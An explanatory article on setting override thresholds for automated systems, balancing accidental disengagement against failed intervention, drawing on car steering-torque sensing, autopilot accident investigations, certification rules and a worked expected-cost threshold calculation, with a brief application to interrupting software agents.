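# How hard it should be for a human to override an AI system

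## What is an override, and how can it fail?

An override is a human input that takes priority over what an automated system is doing. Cars that steer themselves, aircraft autopilots, hospital prescribing software and AI agents on a computer all need a way for a person to overrule them. Their designers have to decide how strong, how long or how complicated that input must be.

While a car is keeping itself in its lane on a straight road, the driver might shift in the seat and touch the bottom of the steering wheel with a knee. The driver might also see a cyclist wobble out from the verge and pull the wheel to go round. Both actions turn the wheel a little, and in most cars the same sensor detects both as a small twist in the steering column. The car should keep steering if a knee touched the wheel, but give way at once if the driver is avoiding a cyclist.

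An override can leave the system on. A driver who presses the accelerator to pass a lorry takes priority over the car's speed control, which can resume when the driver lifts their foot. Under the definition in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, the driver's input has priority "while the system is still active". Deactivation goes further by stopping the system until someone turns it on again.

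The knee can cause an accidental disengagement, which is an override or deactivation that the person did not intend. The pull around the cyclist can end in a failed intervention, which is a deliberate attempt to override that takes effect too late or not at all. The override threshold is the force, duration, movement or number of steps that an input must reach to count as an override.

Drivers report disengaging automation by accident during ordinary use. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Drivers had to nudge the wheel to show that their hands were on it, and several reported disengaging the system by nudging too hard. One described ending up "on a turn with no Autopilot anymore". Another sometimes let a hand hover over the wheel to avoid disengaging the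 system in a bend. The study recruited participants through online Tesla communities and asked open questions, so the interviews show that accidental disengagement happens, but not how often.

Pedals cause the same trouble. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) watched 16 people each drive a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. Three of them accidentally switched off the steering and speed assistance, six times in all, by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator. They noticed after a while that the assistance was off, but could not work out why. One guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to". The drivers were new to the car and might have stopped making the mistake with more practice, although some repeated it within the session.

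Failed interventions are harder to find in interviews, because they matter most in emergencies. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) gives an example of how one could happen. Some cars can disconnect the steering wheel from the road wheels during an automatic swerve, so that a startled driver cannot steer against it. If the car swerves for an obstacle that is not there, the disconnection may leave the driver unable to prevent a crash. Steering that stays connected but is very firm causes a milder version of this problem, because the driver has to push against the motor.

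### Force, torque and the sensor

People push on the rim of the wheel, but the sensor sits in the column. Engineers therefore convert force into torque, which is the turning effect of a force:

torque = force × wheel radius

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, limits the force needed for a steering override to 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, that force produces a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton-metres (Nm).

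The formula includes only the part of the force that acts along the rim. A knee pressing straight up on the bottom of the wheel doesn't turn the wheel, because it pushes towards the hub, but if the knee moves sideways, its full force turns the wheel.

Deliberate steering is often gentle by comparison. In the baseline condition of *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), drivers taking over from automation applied an average of 0.9 Nm in one task and 0.33 Nm in another. On a wheel with a 0.19 m radius, that is about 4.7 N and 1.7 N at the rim. These figures are averages over whole takeovers, and a sharp pull will go well above them, so they do not show how hard people steer in an emergency. But they suggest that a threshold high enough to ignore all knee contact would also ignore a good deal of deliberate steering.

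Most power-steering systems measure torque with a torsion bar, a metal rod that joins the steering wheel to the rest of the steering gear and twists slightly under load. Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues (2020), in *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors*, explain why its reading is an imperfect guide to what the driver is doing. The sensor works from the difference in angle between the two ends of the bar:

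bar torque = bar stiffness × (wheel angle − angle of the bar's lower end)

When the wheel is still, bar torque equals driver torque. When the wheel is speeding up or slowing down, its own inertia enters the reading:

bar torque = driver torque − (wheel inertia × angular acceleration)

With no hands on the wheel, driver torque is zero, but the bar still twists whenever the wheel accelerates. This can happen when the car drives over cobblestones or when the automation steers. If the wheel has an inertia of 0.04 kg·m² and the motor swings it 20 degrees to either side once a second, its acceleration peaks at about 13.8 radians per second squared, so the bar registers about 0.55 Nm with no hands on the wheel. That is more than the average driver torque in the gentler of the two takeover tasks above.

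To address this problem, Moreillon and colleagues built software for the steering supplier JTEKT that continuously removes the effect of the wheel's inertia from the reading to estimate the driver's torque. The software compares this estimate with a threshold to decide whether the driver is holding the wheel. Because a driver's torque passes through zero each time it changes direction, a timer maintains the "hands on" result through those short dips. The engineers tested the method at 20 km/h, on cobblestones and with the motor swinging the wheel. The output matched the true state of the driver's hands, taking about a tenth of a second to detect a grip and under two seconds to detect a release. This is a good result, but the test was at low speed and the company was testing its own method. The engineers also say that reliability depends on how representative the tuning data are.

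Some cars also have a capacitive sensor in the rim, which detects a hand by its electrical properties. Its sensitivity is hard to set. If it is too low, the sensor needs several fingers on the wheel, and if it is too high, a hand near the wheel registers as a touch. Unlike the torsion bar, the sensor can help tell a hand from a knee, because torque in the column with no hand on the rim suggests a knee. This check fails if the driver has a hand resting on the wheel when the knee bumps it.

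Neither sensor measures whether the driver intends to override the system. One of the Tesla drivers told the interviewers that the system disengages when the car jerks the wheel while a driver's hands are on it. Hands that stay still do apply torque to the moving wheel, so a more accurate estimate of driver torque would still detect it.

Telling drivers to keep their hands off the wheel would prevent many such contacts, but a hand on the wheel helps when the automation fails. In *Research of Minimize Steering Grasping to Take over Driver from System*, Odate and Sakamoto put 22 people in a Honda simulator and cut the automation at unpredictable moments, with a visual and audible warning to take over. In a curve, drivers who were touching the wheel tended to react faster than those who were not. On a straight road, hand position made no difference to reaction time as long as the driver was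 looking ahead, but drivers with their hands off the wheel steered more abruptly when they reacted. One finger on the rim was enough to prevent this. If the override threshold is so low that drivers learn to let go of the wheel, they lose these benefits.

### Why reducing one error tends to raise the other

Accidental contacts and deliberate pulls on the steering wheel overlap in strength. Suppose that a knee sometimes produces 2 Nm and that a driver easing round a cyclist sometimes uses only 1.5 Nm. No torque threshold can then accept the driver's pull and reject the knee's. At a threshold of 1 Nm, both override the system. At 3 Nm, neither does, although the driver can still override it by pulling harder, slightly later because torque takes time to build.

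Designers can do better by measuring more than torque, such as how long the input lasts. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) found that drivers who intervene by braking do so in a short pulse, while steering activity stays high for several seconds. An accidental knock from a knee is probably shorter than that, though a knee can also rest against the wheel. The finding also suggests that a minimum duration suited to steering would be wrong for the brake, because drivers normally intervene with a brief press of the pedal.

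Waiting also delays intended overrides. If the system ignored all steering input that lasted less than half a second, it would ignore most knocks, but at 100 km/h the driver avoiding the cyclist would travel about 14 m before the override took effect. With a shorter wait, the system would again mistake some knocks for overrides. Extra cues such as gaze or hand contact can reduce both errors at once when they help the system better distinguish deliberate steering from knocks. Once a designer has used the cues available, however, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

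### Threshold, confirmation and re-engagement

The threshold is the first of three design choices. A designer can also require confirmation, an extra step such as a second press or a typed reason before the input takes effect. The United Nations rule requires the button that switches off automated lane keeping to be protected against unintentional use, and suggests a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. A driver steering round a cyclist has no time for an extra step.

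The remaining choice is the re-engagement rule, which determines how the system resumes after an override or deactivation. It may resume when the driver lets go, wait for a button press, or stay off until the next journey. This rule affects how much help the driver loses after an accidental disengagement. If steering assistance returns as soon as the knee moves away, the driver loses a second or two of help, and a low threshold does little harm provided someone is ready to steer in the meantime. If the driver has to park before using the system again, the same touch can leave them without assistance for the rest of the trip. Automatic return can also be dangerous, because a driver who meant to take over may find the car steering again.

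### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much either error matters also depends on what the person was doing beforehand. With driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep supervising. With automated driving, the system does all the driving under stated conditions, and the driver doesn't need to supervise. When those conditions end, the system asks the driver to take back control, which is called a transition demand.

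A supervising driver should already be watching the road, so they have a fair chance of noticing and correcting the drift after an accidental disengagement. When they pull the wheel deliberately, they have often seen something the car missed. Both points favour an easy override. In automated driving, the person may be reading and a bump to the wheel may have nothing to do with the road, so if the system disengages in response, nobody is steering.

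With some kinds of automated driving, the person might even be asleep. The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping does not allow this, since it requires at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, that the driver is available. But on 24 June 2026 the UN adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that they cover some features that need a person ready to take over and others that do not. If a car of the second kind has a steering wheel, the knee against the rim could belong to someone asleep.

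Drivers do not always distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. In the Gothenburg study, where a hidden driver simulated the automated mode, Kim and colleagues saw five of the 16 participants take their hands off the wheel under driver assistance, which required hands on, and three keep their hands on during automated driving, which did not require it. The driver may therefore not be supervising, even when a designer has set a low override threshold on that assumption.

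### The same problem in software

A person can override a software agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, by interrupting it, refusing to approve a step it has proposed, or taking over and doing the work by hand. An override can fail as an accidental disengagement, such as when a stray keystroke halts an hour-long job, or as a failed intervention, such as when a stop command arrives after the agent has sent the email. The threshold for overriding an agent depends on whether one key press is enough and whether the interrupt takes effect immediately or only after the current action has finished.

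## What have aircraft accidents shown about overrides that were too easy or too hard?

Aircraft accidents provide detailed evidence about overrides that were too easy or too hard, because flight recorders often preserve what the pilot did to the controls and how the aircraft responded. In all the aircraft in this section, each pilot has a control column with a wheel on top. Pushing or pulling the column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that lower or raise the nose. Turning the wheel moves the ailerons, surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft to one side. The autopilot moves the same surfaces with its own actuators, so a pilot who uses the column or wheel while the autopilot is on has to work against it.

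### Eastern Air Lines 401: altitude hold released without a warning

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was about to land at Miami when the green light for the nose wheel failed to come on. The crew abandoned the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet, where the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. While the crew worked on the light, the aircraft descended into the Everglades. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two more died later of their injuries.

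According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a pilot could release the autopilot's altitude hold by pushing or pulling hard enough on either control column. The autopilot then stayed on but held only the angle of the nose, which a pilot could change with light pressure. The autopilot lever did not move and no disconnection warning appeared. The only signs were that a light on the panel went out and "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' displays.

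The flight data recorder registered a slight downward jolt 288 seconds before impact, about when the captain was telling the flight engineer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB thought it conceivable that the captain pressed on the column as he turned to speak, and so released altitude hold. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and the crew took 30 seconds to notice. About two minutes after the jolt, one or both pilots began to reduce engine power, probably to slow the aircraft. With altitude hold off, the lower power and small nose-down movements of the controls put the aircraft into a descent.

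A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, but nobody mentioned it. An amber light would normally have flashed as well, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not work below 2,500 feet. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

The aircraft's two autopilot computers for pitch released altitude hold at different forces. Computer A needed 15 pounds (67 N) on either pilot's control column, and computer B needed 20 pounds (89 N). If computer A was in use, a force between those two values would release altitude hold and remove "ALT" from the captain's display but not the first officer's. The NTSB believed that the crew had probably engaged B, in which case both displays were correct, and concluded that the mismatch was not critical. Five months before the crash, Lockheed had issued an optional modification that lowered computer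 B's release force to 15 pounds.

The accidental release is plausible, but the NTSB instead blamed the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, nevertheless says the NTSB found that an unnoticed, inadvertent disconnection caused the crash.

The low release force probably mattered less than the weak signals that altitude hold was off. The crew had almost five minutes to switch it back on, but they did not know they had lost it. The Gothenburg drivers also took a while to notice that their steering assistance was off. The crew also did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in the mode that remained. Eastern's procedures did not allow pilots to use that mode, so they had little chance to learn. The NTSB recommended that the amber light flash at low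 altitude too, but did not recommend a higher release force.

### Aeroflot 593: half of the autopilot disconnects

On 22 March 1994, an Aeroflot Airbus A310 was cruising on autopilot from Moscow to Hong Kong when one of its captains let his two children take turns in his seat. His 15-year-old son asked whether he could turn the wheel, and the captain agreed. Less than four minutes later the aircraft hit a hillside, and all 75 people on board died.

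According to the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994), the captain used a knob to make the autopilot turn left and then back to the right, as he had done for his daughter. This time the boy and the co-pilot were both holding their wheels slightly to the right while the autopilot was acting to level the wings. Neither had to push hard. Force built up because the autopilot was driving the ailerons while the wheels were held in place, just as a driver's still hands apply torque to a steering wheel that the car is turning. When the total force reached 11 to 13 kilograms-force (kgf), or 108 to 127 N, a torque limiter disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons.

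The rest of the autopilot stayed on and continued to hold altitude, and the displays still showed the mode the captain had selected. No light or alarm signalled the change. A pilot holding one wheel alone would have felt the resistance drop, but a springy rod joined the two wheels, so the force could divide between them. The investigators thought the co-pilot might have missed the change or attributed it to something the boy was doing.

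With nothing to correct the roll, the bank angle at first grew by no more than about one degree per second, too slowly for anyone on board to feel. The boy noticed first and asked, "Why is it turning?" The pilots guessed that the aircraft was entering a holding pattern. About 20 seconds after the ailerons disconnected, the bank passed the operating limit of 45 degrees.

A banked wing has to produce more lift to hold altitude, so the half of the autopilot that was still working kept raising the nose until the wing began to stall. The aircraft was already diving when the force on the column exceeded 15 kgf and the autopilot disengaged completely, this time with an audible warning.

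The aircraft's manual said the autopilot would release the ailerons at a force of 15 to 17 kgf, but it actually released them at a lower force. A threshold that matched the manual might have kept the autopilot connected, but it might only have delayed the release, because the force was still rising as the autopilot worked against the control wheels. A warning would have helped at either threshold. The Russian airworthiness standard already called for a noticeable signal when an accidental movement of the controls could switch off the automatic system. The investigators recommended that Russian specialists and the aircraft's designers find a way to stop the autopilot from releasing the ailerons without warning. They also called for changes to the manual and for training in recovery from unusual attitudes.

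### China Airlines 140: pushing against an autopilot that stays on

Five weeks later, on 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya in Japan. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which switches the aircraft into the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The go lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot's fingers move in the same direction to operate it as to grip the knob.

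According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, the captain noticed the mistake and told the first officer to "disengage it", but go-around mode stayed on. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not establish which pilot, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the landing path. The autopilots instead commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the column forward to descend.

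The first officer's push overpowered the autopilots' control of the elevators but did not switch the autopilots off. They could still move the horizontal stabiliser, the larger tail surface to which the elevators attach. In normal flight, the autopilot adjusts the stabiliser so that the elevators do not have to work continuously, which is called trimming. Here the trimming worked against the first officer, moving the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so the stabiliser's effect gradually outweighed his push.

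He apparently tried to relieve the force on the column with his trim switch, but the switch had no effect while an autopilot was engaged. After about half a minute he disconnected both autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. He told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." A protection system then detected that the aircraft was close to stalling and increased engine thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, tried to continue the landing, and then decided to climb away. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

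An alarm might have alerted the crew to the moving stabiliser. Airbus had designed one to sound during both manual and automatic flight. During certification, the British regulator asked Airbus to reduce the alarm's "excessive operation" during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command. The pilots could still see a trim indicator and two turning trim wheels, but these were beside them in a dark cockpit.

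The crew may also have expected that pushing the column would override the autopilot. On the same aircraft, pilots could help the autopilot capture the landing path by applying force to the column. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, where he may have learned that he could override the autopilot by hand. The A300's manual described overriding as a protection against a faulty autopilot, but it also warned pilots not to override one that was working normally. A pilot who suspected a fault had no clear guidance on which instruction to follow.

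#### The modification that had not reached the aircraft

Airbus already knew about the problem because an A300-600 had gone badly out of trim in March 1985 when its crew and autopilot worked against each other. In response, Airbus designed a modification that switched off the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kgf (147 N) to the column. The French regulator approved the modification in 1988, but it did not work in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing. The aircraft that crashed at Nagoya had this modification.

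Similar incidents followed in go-around mode, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991. In June 1993 Airbus extended the 15 kgf disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed the change as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines decided to modify its flight control computers when they next needed repair, but none went for repair in the ten months before the crash.

The Commission judged that this second modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the stabiliser from moving so far. Even with it, a pilot below 400 feet could still push against an engaged autopilot and leave the aircraft out of trim. The Commission also thought Airbus had been too slow to introduce the changes and had explained the earlier incidents poorly.

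After the accident, the Taiwanese authorities ordered China Airlines to modify its aircraft promptly, and the airline finished in September 1994. French regulators gave operators 24 months to comply, while the FAA gave them 60 days. The NTSB went further, asking the FAA to review the system and require changes as necessary so that a specified force would disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. It also wanted pilots to receive a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moved.

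### Boeing 737 MAX: a familiar override stops working

On earlier Boeing 737s, a pilot who pulled back on the control column opened a cut-out switch that stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which trimmed the nose down when the autopilot was off and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing made it bypass the cut-out.

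In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 346 people in total. Pulling the column raised the elevators but did not stop the stabiliser from moving. The pilots could interrupt the movement with trim switches on the wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it completely, they had to use separate switches on the console between the seats.

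Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep. It also limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so that a pilot could again counter it by pulling the column, although doing so still did not switch MCAS off.

### Comparing the release forces

The investigation reports give forces in different units and for different movements. The table converts them to newtons.

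| Aircraft and control | Release force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L-1011 column, computer A | 15 lb (67 N) | Altitude hold releases |
| L-1011 column, computer B | 20 lb (89 N) | Altitude hold releases |
| A310 wheel, as found after Aeroflot 593 | 11–13 kgf (108–127 N) | Autopilot releases the ailerons but holds altitude |
| A300-600 column with the 1993 modification, go-around mode above 400 feet | More than 15 kgf (147 N) | Autopilot disconnects |

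These figures don't show which threshold is best. Eastern 401 had the lowest release forces, but its crew would have had time to recover if they had noticed the change. Aeroflot 593's autopilot disconnected at a higher force, and its crew had much less time. At Nagoya, no amount of force on the column would have switched the autopilot off in that mode. The forces also act on different controls, so turning the wheel with 110 N is not equivalent to pushing the column with 110 N.

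Accident reports explain how an override failed better than they show how often overrides fail, because investigators study the flights that ended badly. Nobody has a matching count of the times a pilot knocked a control column without consequence, or pushed against an autopilot and successfully took over. Even a well-recorded accident can leave the role of the override threshold uncertain. Investigators printed out 62 kinds of measurement from Eastern 401's data recorder, but could not determine which autopilot computer was on or confirm that anyone had leaned on the column.

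Other causes also make it hard to isolate the effect of the release force. The Commission listed 12 factors behind the Nagoya crash, including the position of the go lever, the automatic increase in thrust and poor coordination between the pilots. Changing the release force would have affected only some of these factors.

### The US certification rule

The US rule for autopilots on large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1329, which the FAA rewrote in 2006, deals with both accidental disengagement and failed intervention. It requires a quick-disengagement control on each pilot's wheel, within easy reach while the pilot is flying. It also requires that the autopilot not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes against it without first switching it off.

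When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a visual and audible warning that is distinct from other cockpit warnings. The aircraft must also show which mode is active and when the mode changes, and the position of a selector switch is not enough to show this. On Eastern 401, the autopilot lever would have stayed in the same place after altitude hold released, so a pilot could not have detected the change by checking the lever.

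The rule also limits transients, the sudden movements that can occur when an autopilot switches off. In normal conditions, switching it off may cause only a minor transient, which the crew can easily handle and which does not significantly reduce safety margins. In rare or abnormal conditions, the movement may be larger and may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must not require exceptional skill or strength. These limits matter because an autopilot can leave the aircraft in a dangerous state after it switches off, as happened with the stabiliser at Nagoya.

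The rule doesn't specify an override force. The FAA's advisory circular on how to comply, AC 25.1329-1, recommends that the autopilot disengage when a pilot applies enough force to show an intention to overpower it, but not when someone gently bumps the column while getting into or out of a seat. Its example is 25 pounds (111 N) at the column or wheel, which has worked on some aircraft in phases of flight other than the approach. That is more than either release force on the L-1011, but less than the 15 kgf in the Airbus modification.

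The circular accepts higher forces for approach, landing and go-around on some aircraft, to avoid unwanted disengagements close to the ground. It also allows designs in which the autopilot stays on when a pilot pushes against it. The manufacturer must then show that a sustained push does not create a hazard, including when the pilot suddenly lets go, and that automatic trim does not work against the pilot in a way that causes unacceptable movement. The NTSB's 1994 recommendation was less flexible and called for Airbus autopilots to disconnect in every mode. The 25-pound figure is specific to a column or wheel, and a small sidestick may need a different one.

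## How can an override threshold be calculated?

The FAA's example of 25 pounds comes from experience with existing aircraft. A designer can also calculate a threshold by treating override as a detection problem, in which the system measures an input and classifies it as deliberate or accidental. The best threshold depends on how often deliberate and accidental inputs occur, how strong they tend to be, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

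### The expected-cost formula

For a torque threshold t, the expected cost over a period of driving is:

expected cost = (rate of accidental inputs × chance that one exceeds t × cost of an accidental disengagement) + (rate of deliberate inputs × chance that one falls below t × cost of a failed intervention)

The costs can be measured in money, injuries or any other unit, because only their ratio affects the best threshold. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) used the same kind of formula for collision warnings and gave the example of treating a missed collision as ten times worse than a false alarm.

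Suppose the designer raises t very slightly. The system now ignores a few more knocks, which lowers the first part of the cost, and a few more deliberate pulls, which raises the second. How many inputs the change affects depends on their density at t, meaning the share of inputs per newton-metre close to that torque. Raising t is worthwhile as long as the saving exceeds the loss, so the cost is lowest where the two are equal:

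accidental rate × accidental density at t × cost of an accidental disengagement = deliberate rate × deliberate density at t × cost of a failed intervention

The rule also has a simpler form, which *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applied to computer security staff deciding which alerts to investigate. For steering, it means that the system should give way when:

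probability that the input is deliberate ≥ cost of an accidental disengagement ÷ (cost of an accidental disengagement + cost of a failed intervention)

If a failed intervention is 50 times as harmful as an accidental disengagement, the right-hand side is 1/51, or about 2%. The system should then give way to many inputs that are probably accidental.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show the method. Accidental torque is normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 Nm and a standard deviation of 0.7 Nm. Deliberate torque is also normally distributed, with a mean of 5 Nm and a standard deviation of 1.5 Nm. There are 20 accidental inputs and 2 deliberate ones per 1,000 hours, and a failed intervention is 50 times as bad as an accidental disengagement.

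At the best threshold, the accidental density must be (2 × 50) ÷ (20 × 1) = 5 times the deliberate density. Writing out the two normal densities and taking logarithms gives:

ln(1.5/0.7) − (t − 1.5)²/(2 × 0.7²) + (t − 5)²/(2 × 1.5²) = ln 5

This quadratic equation has one positive solution, t = 2.34 Nm. The other solution is negative, so it can't be the strength of a pull. The table compares this threshold with some alternatives, counting each accidental disengagement as a loss of 1.

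| Threshold | Accidental disengagements per 1,000 hours | Failed interventions per 1,000 hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nm | 15.2 | 0.008 | 15.6 |
| 2 Nm | 4.8 | 0.046 | 7.0 |
| 2.34 Nm | 2.3 | 0.076 | 6.1 |
| 3 Nm | 0.3 | 0.18 | 9.4 |
| 4 Nm | 0.004 | 0.50 | 25.3 |

With a threshold of 2.34 Nm, the system fails to respond to about 4% of deliberate pulls and disengages for about 11% of accidental knocks. Accidental disengagements still outnumber successful overrides, at 2.3 versus 1.9 per 1,000 hours, because knocks are ten times as common as deliberate pulls.

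If the driver is inattentive and makes only 0.1 deliberate inputs per 1,000 hours, the best threshold rises to 3.18 Nm, because almost any contact with the wheel is now an accidental knock. At that threshold, the system would miss 11% of deliberate inputs, so a driver who does look up and see a hazard is about three times as likely to fail on the first attempt to override. An accidental disengagement also does more harm if nobody is ready to steer. Reducing the cost ratio from 50 to 10 to reflect this raises the threshold to 3.5 Nm.

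Some existing designs fit this pattern. Drivers are supposed to supervise lane-centring assistance, and it typically disengages at a relatively low torque, according to *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* (Shoji, Nakade and colleagues, 2023). The UN rule for automated lane keeping makes the threshold depend on whether the driver is attentive.

The calculated threshold is not very sensitive to the rates. With an attentive driver, doubling the number of deliberate inputs lowers it from 2.34 to 2.08 Nm, and halving the number raises it to 2.57 Nm. Keeping the threshold at 2.34 Nm when the true rate is double would result in a cost only about 8% above the minimum. Reducing the cost ratio from 50 to 10, with the rates unchanged, raises the threshold to 2.83 Nm.

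#### Setting a limit instead of a cost

If people cannot agree on how many accidental disengagements are as bad as one failed intervention, they can set a limit on one error and minimise the other. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) did this for a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. In the steering example, allowing one accidental disengagement per 1,000 hours gives a threshold of 2.65 Nm, at which the system misses 6% of deliberate inputs. Allowing it to miss only 1% gives a threshold of 1.5 Nm, with about ten accidental disengagements per 1,000 hours.

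The designer has to state the limit on false alarms in units that make sense to a driver, such as false alarms per hour. In *Evidence of Absence*, a seemingly strict limit of 1% of time windows produced 58 false alarms per hour. A steering system that checks torque every 10 milliseconds makes 360,000 checks an hour, so even a tiny error rate per check could cause frequent disengagements.

### What a second signal adds

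A second signal, such as gaze, helps by separating inputs that have the same torque, and the formula can show by how much.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers are looking at the road during 95% of deliberate inputs and 50% of accidental ones. The torque distributions are the same as before and don't depend on where the driver is looking. Applying the formula to each case gives a threshold of 2.1 Nm when the driver's eyes are on the road and 3.0 Nm when they are not. Accidental disengagements fall from 2.3 to 2.1 per 1,000 hours and failed interventions fall from 0.076 to 0.060, whereas changing a single torque threshold could reduce one only by increasing the other.

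The improvement depends on how much new information the signal provides. Engineers often describe the separation between two kinds of input as the difference between their means divided by their standard deviation. If two signals are independent and each has equal, normal spreads for both kinds of input, their separations combine as follows:

combined separation = √(first separation² + second separation²)

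If two signals are independent, separations of 3 and 2 combine to about 3.6, the square root of 3² + 2². The combined separation is usually smaller if the signals depend on each other. For example, grip and torque can both rise when a driver braces against a bump.

Steering angle is another signal that depends on torque. *System and method for enhanced steering override detection during automated lane centering* (Lee and Litkouhi, 2015), a General Motors patent, describes a system that predicts both torque and angle from the automation's commands and the car's steering properties. The system can disengage if either measurement differs from its prediction by more than a threshold. The thresholds include a margin for contact the driver does not intend as an override.

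The effect of adding a second check also depends on how the system combines it with the first. If passing either check triggers an override, the system responds to more deliberate inputs but also to more accidental knocks, whereas requiring both makes it ignore more of each. The designer has to choose the two thresholds together to benefit from the extra information.

#### Learning what a deliberate input looks like

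Robots that work beside people face a similar problem, because a person may push an arm to guide it or bump into it by mistake. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to distinguish the two by how the strength of the contact changed over time. In a demonstration, the robot recognised a deliberate push in less than a second. The network classified 89% of samples correctly for the person who had provided the training data, but 82% for four new people. A car would also have to recognise inputs from drivers who were not in its training data.

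These accuracy figures give both errors equal weight, which would be misleading for an override. In the worked example, 20 of every 22 inputs are accidental. A system that ignored every input would be right 91% of the time, but no driver could override it.

### What does waiting cost?

Duration is a convenient second signal, because the torque sensor already provides it. *Transitioning Steering Control from an Autonomous Vehicle to a Driver* (2023), a patent application, gives an example in which the torque must stay above 0.9 (no unit is given) in one direction for 150 milliseconds. Requiring a single direction filters out vibration, which keeps reversing, but a knee resting against the wheel could still pass the test.

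Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, measured how much a history of force helps a robot decide when to let go. They trained a humanoid robot to release a box when a person pulled it, then tested two versions on ten recorded episodes that included taps, shakes and pushes in the wrong direction. The version that used only the current force crossed the release threshold 51 times and made four false releases lasting more than 1.5 seconds. The version that used about 0.9 seconds of force history crossed the threshold three times and made no false releases that long.

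This is a large reduction, but the crossing counts do not show whether the second version missed some genuine pulls. In the training demonstrations, the operator released the box about a second after the person said they were pulling in earnest, and a person taking a box can usually wait that long.

A driver often cannot. At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second, so the distance it travels before the override takes effect is:

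distance = 36.1 × waiting time in seconds

| Waiting time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 5.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 18 m |
| 1 s | 36 m |

If the steering wheel is still connected to the road wheels, the driver can push against the motor during the wait, but may have to use more force than the manoeuvre would otherwise need.

To include the wait in the formula, the designer has to count overrides that take effect too late as failed interventions. A longer wait then reduces the harm from accidental overrides but increases the harm from failed interventions, just as a higher torque threshold does. To limit the increase, the designer can make the wait depend on torque, so that a hard pull takes effect almost at once and a gentle one must last longer. This helps if accidental knocks are rarely hard, as in the worked example.

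### When is taking control worth the effort?

The threshold formula assumes that every deliberate override is worth making. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead calculates when an override would lower the total penalty accumulated over a task. Its model assumes that the human and the automation share a goal and that only one of them is in control at a time. It also assumes that the system responds linearly and that penalties grow with the square of the system's distance from the target.

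While the automation is in control, the calculation compares three options. The gap is the expected future loss from leaving the automation in control minus the expected future loss from having the human in control.

- If the human does nothing, the automation continues and nobody pays a switching cost.
- If the human tries to override, this costs h in attention and effort and transfers control with probability p. The expected saving is p × gap, so trying is worthwhile when the gap is at least h/p.
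- If the human and the automation agree on a handover, control transfers with certainty, but this costs h plus a further a for the automation's part. An override is cheaper than a handover when the gap is no more than a/(1 − p).

An override is therefore the best choice when:

h/p ≤ gap ≤ a/(1 − p)

This range exists only if p is at least h/(h + a). In the main example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so p must be at least 0.6. If p is 0.7, an override is best when the gap is between 0.43 and 0.67.

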